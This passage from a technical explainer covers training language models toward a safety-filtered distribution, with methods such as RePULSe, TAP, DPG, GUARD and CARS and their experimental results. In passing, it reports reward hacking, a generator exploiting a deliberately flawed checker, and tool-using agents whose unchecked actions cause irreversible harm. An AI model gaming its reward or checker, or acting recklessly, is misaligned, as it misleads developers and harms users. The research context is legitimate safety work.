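Two proposed remedies for lost variety would also change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all outputs above a quality threshold so that the optimal model produces them with equal probability. Sinha and colleagues divide each output's reward by its current frequency, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. On a grid task with several equally good destinations, this spread the model over all of them, while the standard method settled on one. But with a pass/fail reward, both methods aim to make every accepted output equally probable, whereas filtered sampling doesn't give natural and clumsy sentences equal probability. Taken literally, the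 target would be mostly gibberish, since most strings of words are nonsense that doesn't describe an injury and so would pass the filter. The methods suit problems with a modest number of distinct good answers, which is the kind of problem their inventors used them for.

### Why the last violations persist

A target of one violation in 100,000 is hard to reach because rejected completions become rare as training approaches it. If each step samples 512 completions, a rejected one appears about every 195 steps at that rate. In the other 194, every completion gets the same reward from the classifier, so subtracting the average leaves no signal to learn from. The KL penalty can still produce an update, but one with no information about which outputs the classifier rejects.

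*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that training directly lowers an output's probability only when the model samples that output. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs have become more probable or the model has learned to avoid similar ones. As the model improves, it samples undesirable outputs less often, so it gets fewer direct corrections.

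In the three-output model above, the violation rate v falls at a speed roughly proportional to v². One factor of v arises because violations are rare, and the other because ordinary gradient steps barely move an output of low probability. Reaching a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 100 times as long as reaching one in 1,000, even with an exact gradient and no sampling noise. Real training may not follow this ratio, because optimisers adjust their step sizes and a language model can generalise from one injury to another. But the slowdown helps explain why a reward curve can look flat long before the violation rate is low enough, since going from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 raises the average reward by less than 0.001.

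A violation rate of one in 100,000 is a sensible goal for the injury task, because a much higher rate could add noticeably to the injuries that the classifier misses. Ziegler and colleagues reported 3.0 missed injuries per 100,000 filtered completions with the baseline classifier and 2.2 with the final one.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad outputs. This model learns to imitate a version of the main model in which low-reward outputs are much more common. At each step, the main model gets an ordinary reinforcement learning update from its own samples, plus an update that directly lowers the probability of the bad outputs the second model has found. The second model's target changes as the main model improves, so its training stays focused on the bad outputs the main model is still likely to produce. That training minimises a forward KL because the second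 model should not miss whole types of bad output.

The first test of RePULSe used a setting where the answer could be calculated exactly. A small language model, DistilGPT2, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and the test measured the total probability of all completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then made almost no further progress. RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

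They then trained models of 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict cutoff. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so they gave every method the same number of samples but updated the main model half as many times with RePULSe. It still achieved a better tradeoff between bad outputs and average performance. They measured average performance as reward minus the KL penalty, which shows how close the model is to π* by the identity derived above, so the extra suppression did not simply push the model away from its target.

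The evidence covers small models, short outputs and strong KL penalties. Standard methods with twice as many updates did better when penalties were weaker and training took longer to converge. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder when the original model rarely misbehaves, because the second model then has little to learn from. In their limited tests, a graded reward for finding bad outputs worked better than a pass/fail cutoff, which provides no training signal when no sample falls below it. For a distilled generator, this suggests using the classifier's score to find violations and its verdict to define the target, a combination they did not test. The second model would also be trained to produce what the filter forbids, so a developer would have to keep it secure.

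*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how much each sample counts. It studies language models that use software tools to carry out harmless requests, where acting without checking first usually works but occasionally causes irreversible damage. The standard method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO made all the models less safe than before training, because checking slightly lowers the reward every time and damage is rare.

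Larger penalties did not fix this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the increase. If one attempt in a group of 16 fails and the others earn equal rewards, the failure counts as about −3.9 however large the penalty is. TAP gives each attempt a weight that rises exponentially as its reward falls. With Qwen3-8B, one of the models, 31% of hazardous episodes on one main benchmark ended in harm before training, 86% after GRPO and none after TAP. On the other main benchmark, the figures were 92%, 99.7% and 67%.

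TAP would help less with an injury filter. When rewards take only two values, the method doesn't change the balance within a group, so one failure among 16 samples still counts 15 times as much as each success. It only makes that group's update about four times larger. It also cannot learn from a failure that appears in no sample, and the hazards in its tests occurred in roughly one episode in ten. Dong and colleagues raised that share to 40% during training on some of their benchmarks, then corrected the weights to match real use. A developer with a filter could do something similar by training more often on prompts with low acceptance rates, which the classifier can identify without human labels.

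Other methods are meant to measure or predict the rare failures that remain, rather than remove them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate the probability of such failures with fewer samples, by drawing from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that its results on a few tasks accurately predict its worst performance on many.

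### Inference or reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the formula for π* that KL-penalised training is really Bayesian inference rather than reinforcement learning. In their account, the base generator is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, meaning the prior updated on the evidence. KL-penalised training fits a model to the posterior, a method statisticians call variational inference, while rejection sampling draws from the posterior without training anything. On this view, the two steps of Redwood's plan were two ways of solving the same inference problem.

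They support the claim by considering reward maximisation and distribution matching separately. Maximising reward alone leads to collapse. Methods that match a target distribution without maximising reward, such as one that reduces the forward KL to a stated target, work about as well as KL-penalised training. They argue that KL-penalised training must therefore work because it matches a distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, goes further and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching.

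The two descriptions give the same gradient, so the name can't change the training, but it can change what a developer does. A developer who thinks of the KL penalty as a way to keep training stable may reduce it until the reward looks best, or drop it, as Kruszewski and colleagues note that some researchers do. Treating β as part of the target's definition makes it clear that dropping it removes the target. The inference view also separates two faults that look alike in a list of bad outputs. If the generator writes too many ambiguous scenes because its reward was log s, its target is wrong and more training won't help. If it writes only about windows under a pass/fail reward with a positive β, the target is fine and the developer should look for a better way to fit it.

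The view is less useful for problems during training. Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers little guidance on choosing settings and does not yet explain why the average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence as training proceeds. It also does not make rare violations easier to find, because a method that fits a posterior by sampling from the current model produces just as few of them to learn from. Korbak's thesis shows that reinforcement learning techniques for reducing noise in gradient estimates also improve distribution matching.

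## Lean proofs: one filtered target, several ways to train towards it

When a generator trained on a classifier's verdicts turns out badly, the fault may lie in the verdicts or in the training. Kruszewski and colleagues used a filter that makes practically no mistakes, so any losses in their trained generators came from the training. The generators wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so b(y) is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Although the experiment was not about safety, it compared several ways of training towards the filtered distribution g.

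### Distributional policy gradient

The method they built on, distributional policy gradient or DPG, makes a small change to the ordinary policy gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies each sample's direction ∇ log π(y) by its reward, which here is b(y). DPG multiplies it by

w(y) = g(y)/π(y) = a(y)b(y) / (Z π(y)).

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, derived this weight from the forward KL. The gradient of KL(g||π) is

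−average over y drawn from g of [ ∇ log π(y) ].

Drawing from g would require the slow loop. Multiplying and dividing by π(y) turns the expression into an average over the model's own samples:

−average over y drawn from π of [ g(y)/π(y) × ∇ log π(y) ].

Stepping against this gradient lowers the forward KL, and the step is a policy gradient with w in place of the reward.

DPG weights each output by its probability under the filtered process, g, divided by its probability under the current model, π. In the two-token example, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a point where "A ok" made up 1.3% of the output instead of the 9% it has under g, while "B ok" had its correct share of 91%. The ordinary reward is 1 for both, but DPG's weights are 7.2 for "A ok", 1 for "B ok" and 0 for "A bad". The average weight is always 1, so subtracting 1 as a baseline leaves 6.2, 0 and −1. Training then makes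 "A ok" more likely and "A bad" less likely. Once π equals g, every weight is 1, so subtracting the baseline leaves 0 and the model stops changing.

The developer can compute a(y) from the base generator and π(y) from the model in training, but has to estimate Z. The average of a(y)b(y)/π(y) over draws from π equals Z, so Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the samples they were already using for training. Four samples per problem were enough, and estimating Z in advance from 128 samples of the base generator gave no clear advantage. For a single prompt, dividing by Z only rescales the step. Across prompts, however, leaving Z out would make the average weight on each prompt Z instead of 1. Training would then nearly ignore the prompts on which the base generator rarely passes the filter, which are the most important prompts when the filter is for safety.

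Parshakova and colleagues tested DPG on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a fixed pattern. Exact filtering was feasible there, and DPG did about as well as supervised training on accepted samples. They had trouble getting DPG to converge when they sampled from the constantly changing model, so they sampled from a frozen copy and replaced it only when the model had improved.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman then used DPG to control what GPT-2 wrote in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). Some of their 17 filters required a particular word, and others used a classifier, as a safety filter does. For a filter that accepted only very positive text, they drew 10,000 samples from each trained model. The model trained with a KL penalty wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times. The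 examples they printed from DPG each appeared once. But DPG's average acceptance rate was still below 100% when they stopped training after 30,000 steps.

### From forward KL to reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues extended DPG to α-divergences, a family of measures that runs from forward KL to reverse KL. They call the result α-DPG. For α between 0 and 1, the divergence is

D_α(π, g) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α g(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)].

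As α approaches 0 it becomes KL(g||π), and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(π||g). The training weight changes from w to w^(1−α), which they capped because a few very large weights can make training unstable when α is small. For the drifting two-token generator, the weights are:

| α | "A ok" | "B ok" | "A bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
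| 0.999 | 1.002 | 1 | 0 |

At α = 0.999, every accepted output has almost the same weight and every rejected one has none. This weighting is the pass/fail reward, so training at this end of the range is ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Fine-tuning on accepted samples is at the other end, α = 0. If the samples come from the base generator instead of the current model, the weight there becomes g(y)/a(y), which is 1/Z for every accepted output and 0 for every rejected one, so the developer trains only on the texts that pass. DPG has two practical advantages over this. Its samples come from a model whose outputs pass more and more often, and it draws new samples at every step, whereas fine-tuning can overfit to a fixed pool.

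A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues proved shows what α trades off. Let P be the model's acceptance rate and π_A its distribution over accepted outputs only. Then

D_α(π, g) = (1 − P^α) / [α(1 − α)] + P^α D_α(π_A, g).

The first term penalizes violations, and the second penalizes wrong proportions among accepted outputs. Suppose one generator matches g except that 1% of its outputs are violations, and another never violates the filter but has lost outputs that make up half of g. At α = 0.25, the divergence is 0.013 for the first and 2.2 for the second. At α = 0.999, it is 10 for the first and 0.69 for the second. The developer's choice of α therefore determines how many lost outputs to accept in return for fewer violations.

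In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues had already extended DPG to f-divergences, a wider family that includes these. They found no divergence that was best for every purpose, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, often beat forward KL by a wide margin.

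### The experiment and its results

The base generator was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues used 10,000 problems known to be solvable and kept 200 for testing. Training lasted 200 steps, each with 512 attempted proofs, usually four for each of 128 problems. The main ordinary training method was GRPO without a KL penalty or the usual division by the group's standard deviation.

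They then drew 256 proofs for each test problem and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is valid. If a generator's acceptance rate on a problem is q, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Averaged over the problems, pass@1 is the acceptance rate, and pass@256 measures coverage, the share of problems the generator can solve in 256 attempts.

| Generator | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
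| Base generator | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO gained almost 15 points on single attempts, but with 256 attempts it solved 11 fewer problems than the base generator. The base generator overtook it at about 16 attempts. Training with α = 0.999 gave much the same result as GRPO, as expected from the algebra. α = 0.25 had the best coverage, solving 177 problems to GRPO's 162, and still gained about 7 points on single attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, argues that a method that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256 has not solved the problem.

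None of the trained generators came close to reproducing the loop. With a cap of 256 tries, filtering the base generator would return a valid proof for 86.5% of the problems. The trained generators' best single-attempt score was 72.2%, at α = 0.997.

After GRPO, many problems that the base generator had solved only some of the time became easy, with at least 80% of attempts succeeding, but others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, and only three became unsolvable.

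The proofs also became less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the generators' choices of premises, the earlier theorems that a proof cites. The base generator's choices were as varied as an even choice among about 63 premises. The equivalent number was 48 for α = 0.25 and 13 for GRPO.

When each model attempted one test problem 16 times, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof every time. That proof was also highly probable under the base generator, so checking how probable the outputs were under that generator would not have revealed a problem. One test problem can't show how often such complete repetition happens, but the entropy figures suggest that the loss of variety was widespread.

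### How general the loss is

The test has only 200 problems. The base generator trails α = 0.25 by four problems, which could easily be chance. Coverage also changes unevenly with α, falling from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97, although pass@1 hardly changes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether nine public models solved more problems than their base models with few attempts but fewer with many. At the usual length limits, only one showed statistical evidence of this pattern, and only narrowly. Those limits can distort the comparison, because base models often write longer answers that get cut off. With a much higher limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. Yang also trained several models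 from a single base model. All four trained with GRPO fell behind it at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while one trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

Any loss came from a small minority of problems. Reinforcement learning improved results on hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. The equivalent failure in a distilled generator would be a few prompts on which it nearly always writes something the classifier rejects, despite a high average acceptance rate.

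### Why the training methods disagree

If the model could represent g exactly and training always found the best fit, the choice of α would make no difference. Dymetman constructed a small example in which the model cannot represent g. Each output has three tokens, each one of three symbols, and the filter accepts an output if its first and last tokens match. The model being trained conditions only on the preceding token, so it cannot use the first token when it generates the last. The base generator conditions on both earlier tokens, and 35% of its outputs pass the filter.

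When the model is trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, 99.3% of its outputs are a single sequence, the same symbol three times. Repeating a symbol is an easy way for such a limited model to pass. The best fit under forward KL keeps all nine acceptable sequences, but only 39% of its outputs are accepted. Strictness and variety conflict here, and each divergence leads to a different compromise.

Training can also fail when no such conflict exists. A model that saw both earlier tokens could represent g, but it still collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the start with a very small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for Lean, which they did not run, in which α would rise gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the training path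 would be part of the problem.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the loss in terms of strategies that a model shares across problems. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, shifting probability towards the strategies that succeed most often raises the average success rate but makes the model less likely to solve some problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without lowering its success rate on any of them.

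### What changes with a safety filter

A story filter is much closer to that second case, because a sentence such as "He looked out of the window" would pass after almost any prompt. In Lean, a generator that loses variety eventually fails to prove some theorems, because they need unusual proofs. Pass rates on the injury filter would not reveal the same loss. On a prompt where 70% of the base generator's completions pass, pass@4 is already above 99%, and a generator that always writes the window sentence would score 100% at any number of attempts, despite having lost nearly everything the filtered process could write. Detecting the loss requires a separate test that compares the trained generator's outputs with those of the filtered process.

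Violations also matter more with unsafe text, which may reach a reader, than with invalid proofs, which do little harm because Lean rejects them. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that their methods keep more diversity "at the cost of less strict adherence to the verifier's feedback". They see little risk in this for theorem proving, but say it could be more concerning when developers try to align a model with specific policies or behaviours. One remedy they mention is to keep using the verifier after training, as Kim and colleagues propose.

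In the Lean results, 38% of attempts were invalid at α = 0.25 and 28% at α = 0.999. These figures are a poor guide to how many extra violations a lower α would produce with a safety filter, because many Lean attempts fail on account of the problem's difficulty, whereas leaving an injury out of a story takes little skill. The comparison of the two faulty generators is a better reason for caution, since at α = 0.25 a violation rate of 1% adds so little to the divergence that training penalizes it only weakly.

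### Other divergences and a second signal

Some methods from 2026 change the training objective to lose less variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one, LAD, which replaces average reward with an f-divergence objective that preserves the previous model's proportions among correct answers. If training started from the base generator and every step did this exactly, the accepted outputs would keep the proportions they have under g.

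Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, use f-divergences differently, to separate answers with above-average rewards from those with below-average ones. Their method did better than GRPO on mathematics. For safety training, where the reward came from a learned model, they added human preference data. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the developer wanted.

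*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies b(y) by the estimated probability that a person, rather than the generator, wrote the output y, and uses the product as the reward. A discriminator trained alongside the generator estimates this probability. If the generator repeats itself, the discriminator can recognise the repeated output, and the reward for that output falls.

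In the story-writing test, a language model gave the verdict by comparing each story with one written by a person. The combined reward raised the generator's win rate from 2% to 22%, and its stories were much more varied than those from training on the verdict alone. Another test used number puzzles and a deliberately flawed checker. The generator learned to exploit the flaw under ordinary reinforcement learning, while the combined reward raised its true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little exploitation.

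A developer could adapt this method to distillation by training the discriminator to tell the generator's outputs from those of the filtered process. A perfect discriminator would return g(y)/[g(y) + π(y)], which equals w/(1 + w). For the drifting two-token generator, that is 0.88 for "A ok", 0.5 for "B ok" and 0 for "A bad". These rewards rank outputs in the same order as DPG's weights but never exceed 1, and computing them requires neither Z nor the base generator's probabilities. The developer would still need accepted samples from the loop. Damani and colleagues instead used human examples, which contain information that the checker lacks.

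## GUARD: train the generator, then keep the filter

All the generators trained on Lean proofs still produced some invalid ones, and Kruszewski and colleagues mentioned keeping the verifier after training as one remedy. Kim and colleagues had already combined a trained generator with a filter in 2024, in a method they called GUARD. It runs the same loop as ordinary filtered generation but draws candidates from a trained generator π instead of the base generator. Training raises the share of candidates that pass, and the filter discards the rest, so the loop never returns an output that the classifier rejects. However, its outputs no longer follow the filtered distribution g exactly.

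### Why training alone gives no guarantee

Training can make rejected outputs rare but not impossible. A language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. No power of e is zero, so every text keeps some probability, whatever the training method.

Banning tokens at each step does give forbidden outputs zero probability, but it distorts the rest of the distribution, as in the two-token example, where A and B kept equal weight instead of the filter's 0.09 and 0.91. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes a far worse case, in which the only acceptable continuation of A has a probability of 0.0001. About one in 10,000 filtered outputs would then start with A, but with banning, half of the outputs still would. The paper also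 reports a test in which a language model summarised the history of artificial intelligence with the letter "a" banned. The model wrote about "computionl modeles" because it kept starting words it was not allowed to finish.

Banning tokens may not even produce a valid text. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is writing JSON, a data format with nested brackets, and keeps opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Each step is allowed because the text could still be completed validly, but the model never closes the brackets. As far as they know, all the widely used systems for structured output have this weakness.

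Many systems also set small probabilities to zero during ordinary generation. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. These cutoffs don't resolve the softmax argument, even though training could push every forbidden token below them, because a cutoff applies to one token at a time and a violation can consist entirely of likely tokens. If each of the six words in "he fell and broke his arm" has a probability of 0.3, the sentence appears about once in 1,400 outputs, and no ordinary cutoff would remove any of its words. Cutoffs can also delete acceptable outputs. In the two-token base generator, a cutoff at 0.2 would remove "ok" after A and keep "bad". Kim and colleagues used neither method in their "amazing" experiment, because both distort the base generator's distribution.

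### The impossibility theorem

Kim and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, even a cleverer generator cannot, in general, get all the zeros right. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. It implies that for some problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly tell whether one exists. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

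If P ≠ NP, there are a polynomial-time base generator and a polynomial-time filter for which no generator that computes its next-token probabilities in polynomial time has the distribution g (their Theorem 1).

The proof uses lists of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3" together with "not x1 or not x3". Making x1 and x2 true and x3 false satisfies both conditions, while making only x2 true breaks the first. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but deciding whether a long list has any solution is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can do it if P ≠ NP. The argument then runs as follows:

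1. Let the base generator write a list of conditions followed by a proposed solution, giving every combination some probability.
2. Let the filter accept the text only if the solution satisfies every condition.
3. Under g, a list then has a positive probability only if it has a solution.
4. Suppose some fast generator π had the distribution g. Feed it a list as the beginning of a text and multiply its next-token probabilities. The product is positive exactly when the list has a solution.
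5. So π would quickly decide whether any list has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

For an ordinary softmax model the conclusion is trivial, because such a model gives every text a probability above zero. The proof matters because it requires only that the same texts be possible under π and g, so it also covers generators that ban tokens or cut off unlikely ones.

The argument grew out of *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, by Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021). Under a somewhat stronger assumption, they showed that unlimited training data and computation would not help either, unless the model's size grew faster than any fixed power of the text's length. For some distributions, even approximating the next-token probabilities is NP-hard. A footnote in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) gives an extreme case, a filter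 that accepts only binary strings with a certain cryptographic property. A language model could train on huge numbers of accepted strings and still have no chance of generalising to new ones.

Theorem 1 concerns exact equality in the worst case. It sets no minimum distance between π and g, so a trained generator could still be extremely close to g. It also doesn't rule out exact equality for some easy filters. If the filter requires a particular opening, the generator can start from that opening. If the base generator is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the last few, a program can calculate g exactly for a filter that bans or requires a word.

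Pachet and Roy (2026) explain in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that exact conditioning is manageable when a fixed-size summary captures everything about the text so far that affects the filter and the rest of the text. An n-gram model has such a summary, but a neural language model can depend on the whole text. For such models, they proved that even computing the probability of stopping at exactly a given length can be as hard as counting the solutions to a list of conditions like those above.

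These proofs all use specially constructed generators or filters with hard problems hidden in the text. Predicting whether a story opening will lead to an injury doesn't obviously involve such a problem, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an injury filter to be hard to approximate. The softmax argument matters more to a developer because it applies to every filter that rejects anything.

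### Closeness and acceptance

Since training leaves some distance between π and g, the developer needs to know what that distance costs. As in the Lean work, let P be π's acceptance rate and π_A its distribution over accepted outputs only. GUARD's outputs follow π_A. For an accepted output, π(y) = P × π_A(y), so

log [g(y)/π(y)] = log [g(y)/π_A(y)] − log P.

Averaging both sides over outputs of g gives Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2:

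KL(g||π) = KL(g||π_A) − log P.

The loop needs 1/P tries on average, so each extra nat of −log P multiplies the number of tries by about 2.7. The term KL(g||π_A) measures the fidelity lost when π drops acceptable outputs or changes their proportions. Discarding violations does not reduce this loss.

The two-token generators show how the total divides:

| Generator | Acceptance rate P | −log P | KL(g‖π_A) | KL(g‖π) |
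|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 55% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Partway through reinforcement learning | 92% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "bad" banned after A | 100% | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Always "B ok" | 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Neither term can be negative, so a small total guarantees that both are small. If KL(g||π) is 0.1 nats, at least 90% of candidates pass and π_A is within 0.1 nats of g. This is why Kim and colleagues train on forward KL. A high acceptance rate alone does not guarantee fidelity, as the last two rows show.

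The theorem holds separately for each prompt, and a generator can have a low average forward KL but still need many tries on a few prompts. In the earlier example of 99 easy prompts and one very hard one, the average of −log P is 0.17 nats, which would imply 1.2 tries per prompt, but the actual average is 11.1.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on the two tasks described earlier, writing text that includes the word "amazing" and giving gloomy stories happy endings. For the first task, the base generator was Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. For the second, it was a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories. This model had to continue five openings, such as one about an uncle who falls ill and can't afford health care.

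| Task | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after | Average tries before | Average tries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 | 2.4 |
| Happy endings | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 | 3.3 |

Training reduced the average number of tries needed for an accepted output about 180-fold on the first task and 60-fold on the second. The filter was still necessary, since 58% and 69% of the trained generators' outputs failed it. But training made a cap on the number of tries almost harmless. On the happy endings, the chance that 100 tries all fail fell from 61% to practically zero. The test used only five openings, so it provides little evidence about how acceptance varies across prompts.

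On the "amazing" task, the filtered outputs were 0.633 nats from g, so GUARD gave texts from g, on a geometric average, about 53% of the probability that g gives them. The acceptance term, −log 0.416, adds 0.88 nats, for a total of about 1.5. The base generator's total was 6.1 nats, all from the acceptance term.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a sampler that wrote normally for 29 tokens and, if "amazing" had not appeared, forced it in as the last token. Every text passed the filter, yet the sampler was 6.06 nats from g, almost exactly as far as the untrained base generator. This follows from the theorem, because the sampler gives any text with "amazing" in the first 29 tokens the same probability as the base generator does, and so makes almost none of g's texts more likely. The extra acceptances all come from texts with "amazing" forced in as the last token.

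### Prompting, fine-tuning and DPG

GUARD can use any method to train or steer the generator. Kim and colleagues compared DPG, fine-tuning on accepted samples, and prompting the base generator with an instruction such as 'Next sentence should contain "amazing".' In each case, the filter removed the samples that failed.

Prompting raised acceptance without any training, but the accepted texts were far from g. The word "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning, in generic sentences, and stories turned cheerful too early. The texts were also more alike. Kim and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which counts sequences of words that one text shares with others from the same generator, and with the average similarity of the texts' meanings as another language model represents them. Lower figures mean more variety:

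| Task and measure | Filtered base generator (g) | DPG plus filter | Prompting plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing", shared five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "amazing", similarity of meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy endings, shared five-word sequences | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Happy endings, similarity of meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

DPG almost matched g's variety on both tasks. Two sets of texts can be equally varied and still differ, but Kim and colleagues also plotted the texts by meaning and found that the two sets overlapped.

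Fine-tuning on accepted samples improved at first and then plateaued. It minimizes the same forward KL as DPG, so the likely cause is too few accepted samples. From a budget of 800,000 samples, fine-tuning gets only about 1,840 texts containing "amazing", whereas DPG gets more accepted texts per batch as its model improves.

But DPG has the same shortage at the start, since a batch of 2,000 samples from the base generator contains about five accepted texts. Kim and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 samples from the base generator with a prompt, kept those that passed, and fine-tuned the generator on them without the prompt. They then trained it with DPG. On the "amazing" task, for every result from fine-tuning, DPG with this prompted start produced one that was better on both acceptance and closeness.

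The prompt biases these texts, but it affects only the starting point of training. DPG's target is still g, and its weight g(y)/π(y) is below 1 for texts that the prompted start has made too common and above 1 for those it has made too rare. This correction works only on texts that the model samples, so if the start almost eliminated some kind of story, DPG could take a long time to restore it.

A developer can also use more computation after training to correct the remaining distortion. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts an output with probability min(1, g(y)/(βπ(y))), where β sets how strict the sampler is and is unrelated to the KL penalty. It discards violations and some acceptable outputs that π produces too often. Starting from a deliberately poor generator about 2 nats from g, Kim and colleagues halved a rough measure of the distance with 1.36 times as much sampling. Cutting it to a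 tenth took almost ten times as much. A more elaborate method, which makes a random walk through accepted outputs, needed 10 and 50 times as much for the same two reductions. Training a generator that is already close to g therefore takes less computation than correcting a poor one at every use.

### Cheaper rejection sampling without training

A developer may not need to train anything if a program can detect early that a text is bound to fail. Parys and colleagues use such early checks in Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS), the exact sampler that records every beginning it has ruled out. For each beginning u, CARS keeps an upper limit p(u) on the chance that a text starting with u will pass. The limit starts at 1 and falls as CARS rules out continuations. CARS then multiplies the base generator's probability for each possible next token t by p(ut)/p(u), where ut is u followed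 by t.

This is the correction a perfect distilled generator would make, but with upper limits instead of the true chances of acceptance. In the two-token example, suppose the first draw is "A bad". CARS rules it out, so the limit after A falls to 0.1 and the limit for the empty text falls to 0.55. The next draw starts with A with probability 0.5 × 0.1/0.55, or about 0.09, which is already correct.

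CARS's samples are exact even while the limits are too high, because it removes only texts that cannot pass and scales up all the others equally, so accepted outputs keep their proportions. Each draw can also rule out more than the rejected text itself. At every position, CARS uses a checker to find which next tokens could still lead to a valid text and rules out all the others at once.

Ordinary rejection sampling needed 793 samples on average to collect 100 valid molecules, written as strings in a chemical notation, and CARS needed 183. On a task that turned questions into database queries, CARS used 1.11 samples per query, compared with 2.06 for ordinary rejection sampling, and 57.8% of the CARS queries returned the right result. Banning tokens used one sample per query, but only 52.5% of those queries were right, so the distortion reduced accuracy.

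Parys and colleagues found that CARS helps most when fewer than about half of ordinary samples pass and the rule allows few tokens at each position. It works poorly when failing samples don't share their first few tokens. For example, if a rule only requires a particular token at position 20, the first 19 tokens can be anything, so each rejection rules out very few other samples. On one test that required an unusual database command, CARS accepted fewer than one sample in 1,000. Memory can also be a problem. The median run used 431 megabytes, but one used 285 gigabytes.

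CARS is therefore well suited to computer code, chemical formulas and data formats. It is poorly suited to Kim and colleagues' tasks, because a text without "amazing" can still add the word in its final tokens, and the sentiment classifier judges only the last sentence of a story. A safety classifier that scores finished texts is also hard to apply early, since a story about a knife may turn out to be about cooking. Without early checks, CARS could exclude only whole texts it had already rejected, and a language model is unlikely to write the same long story twice.

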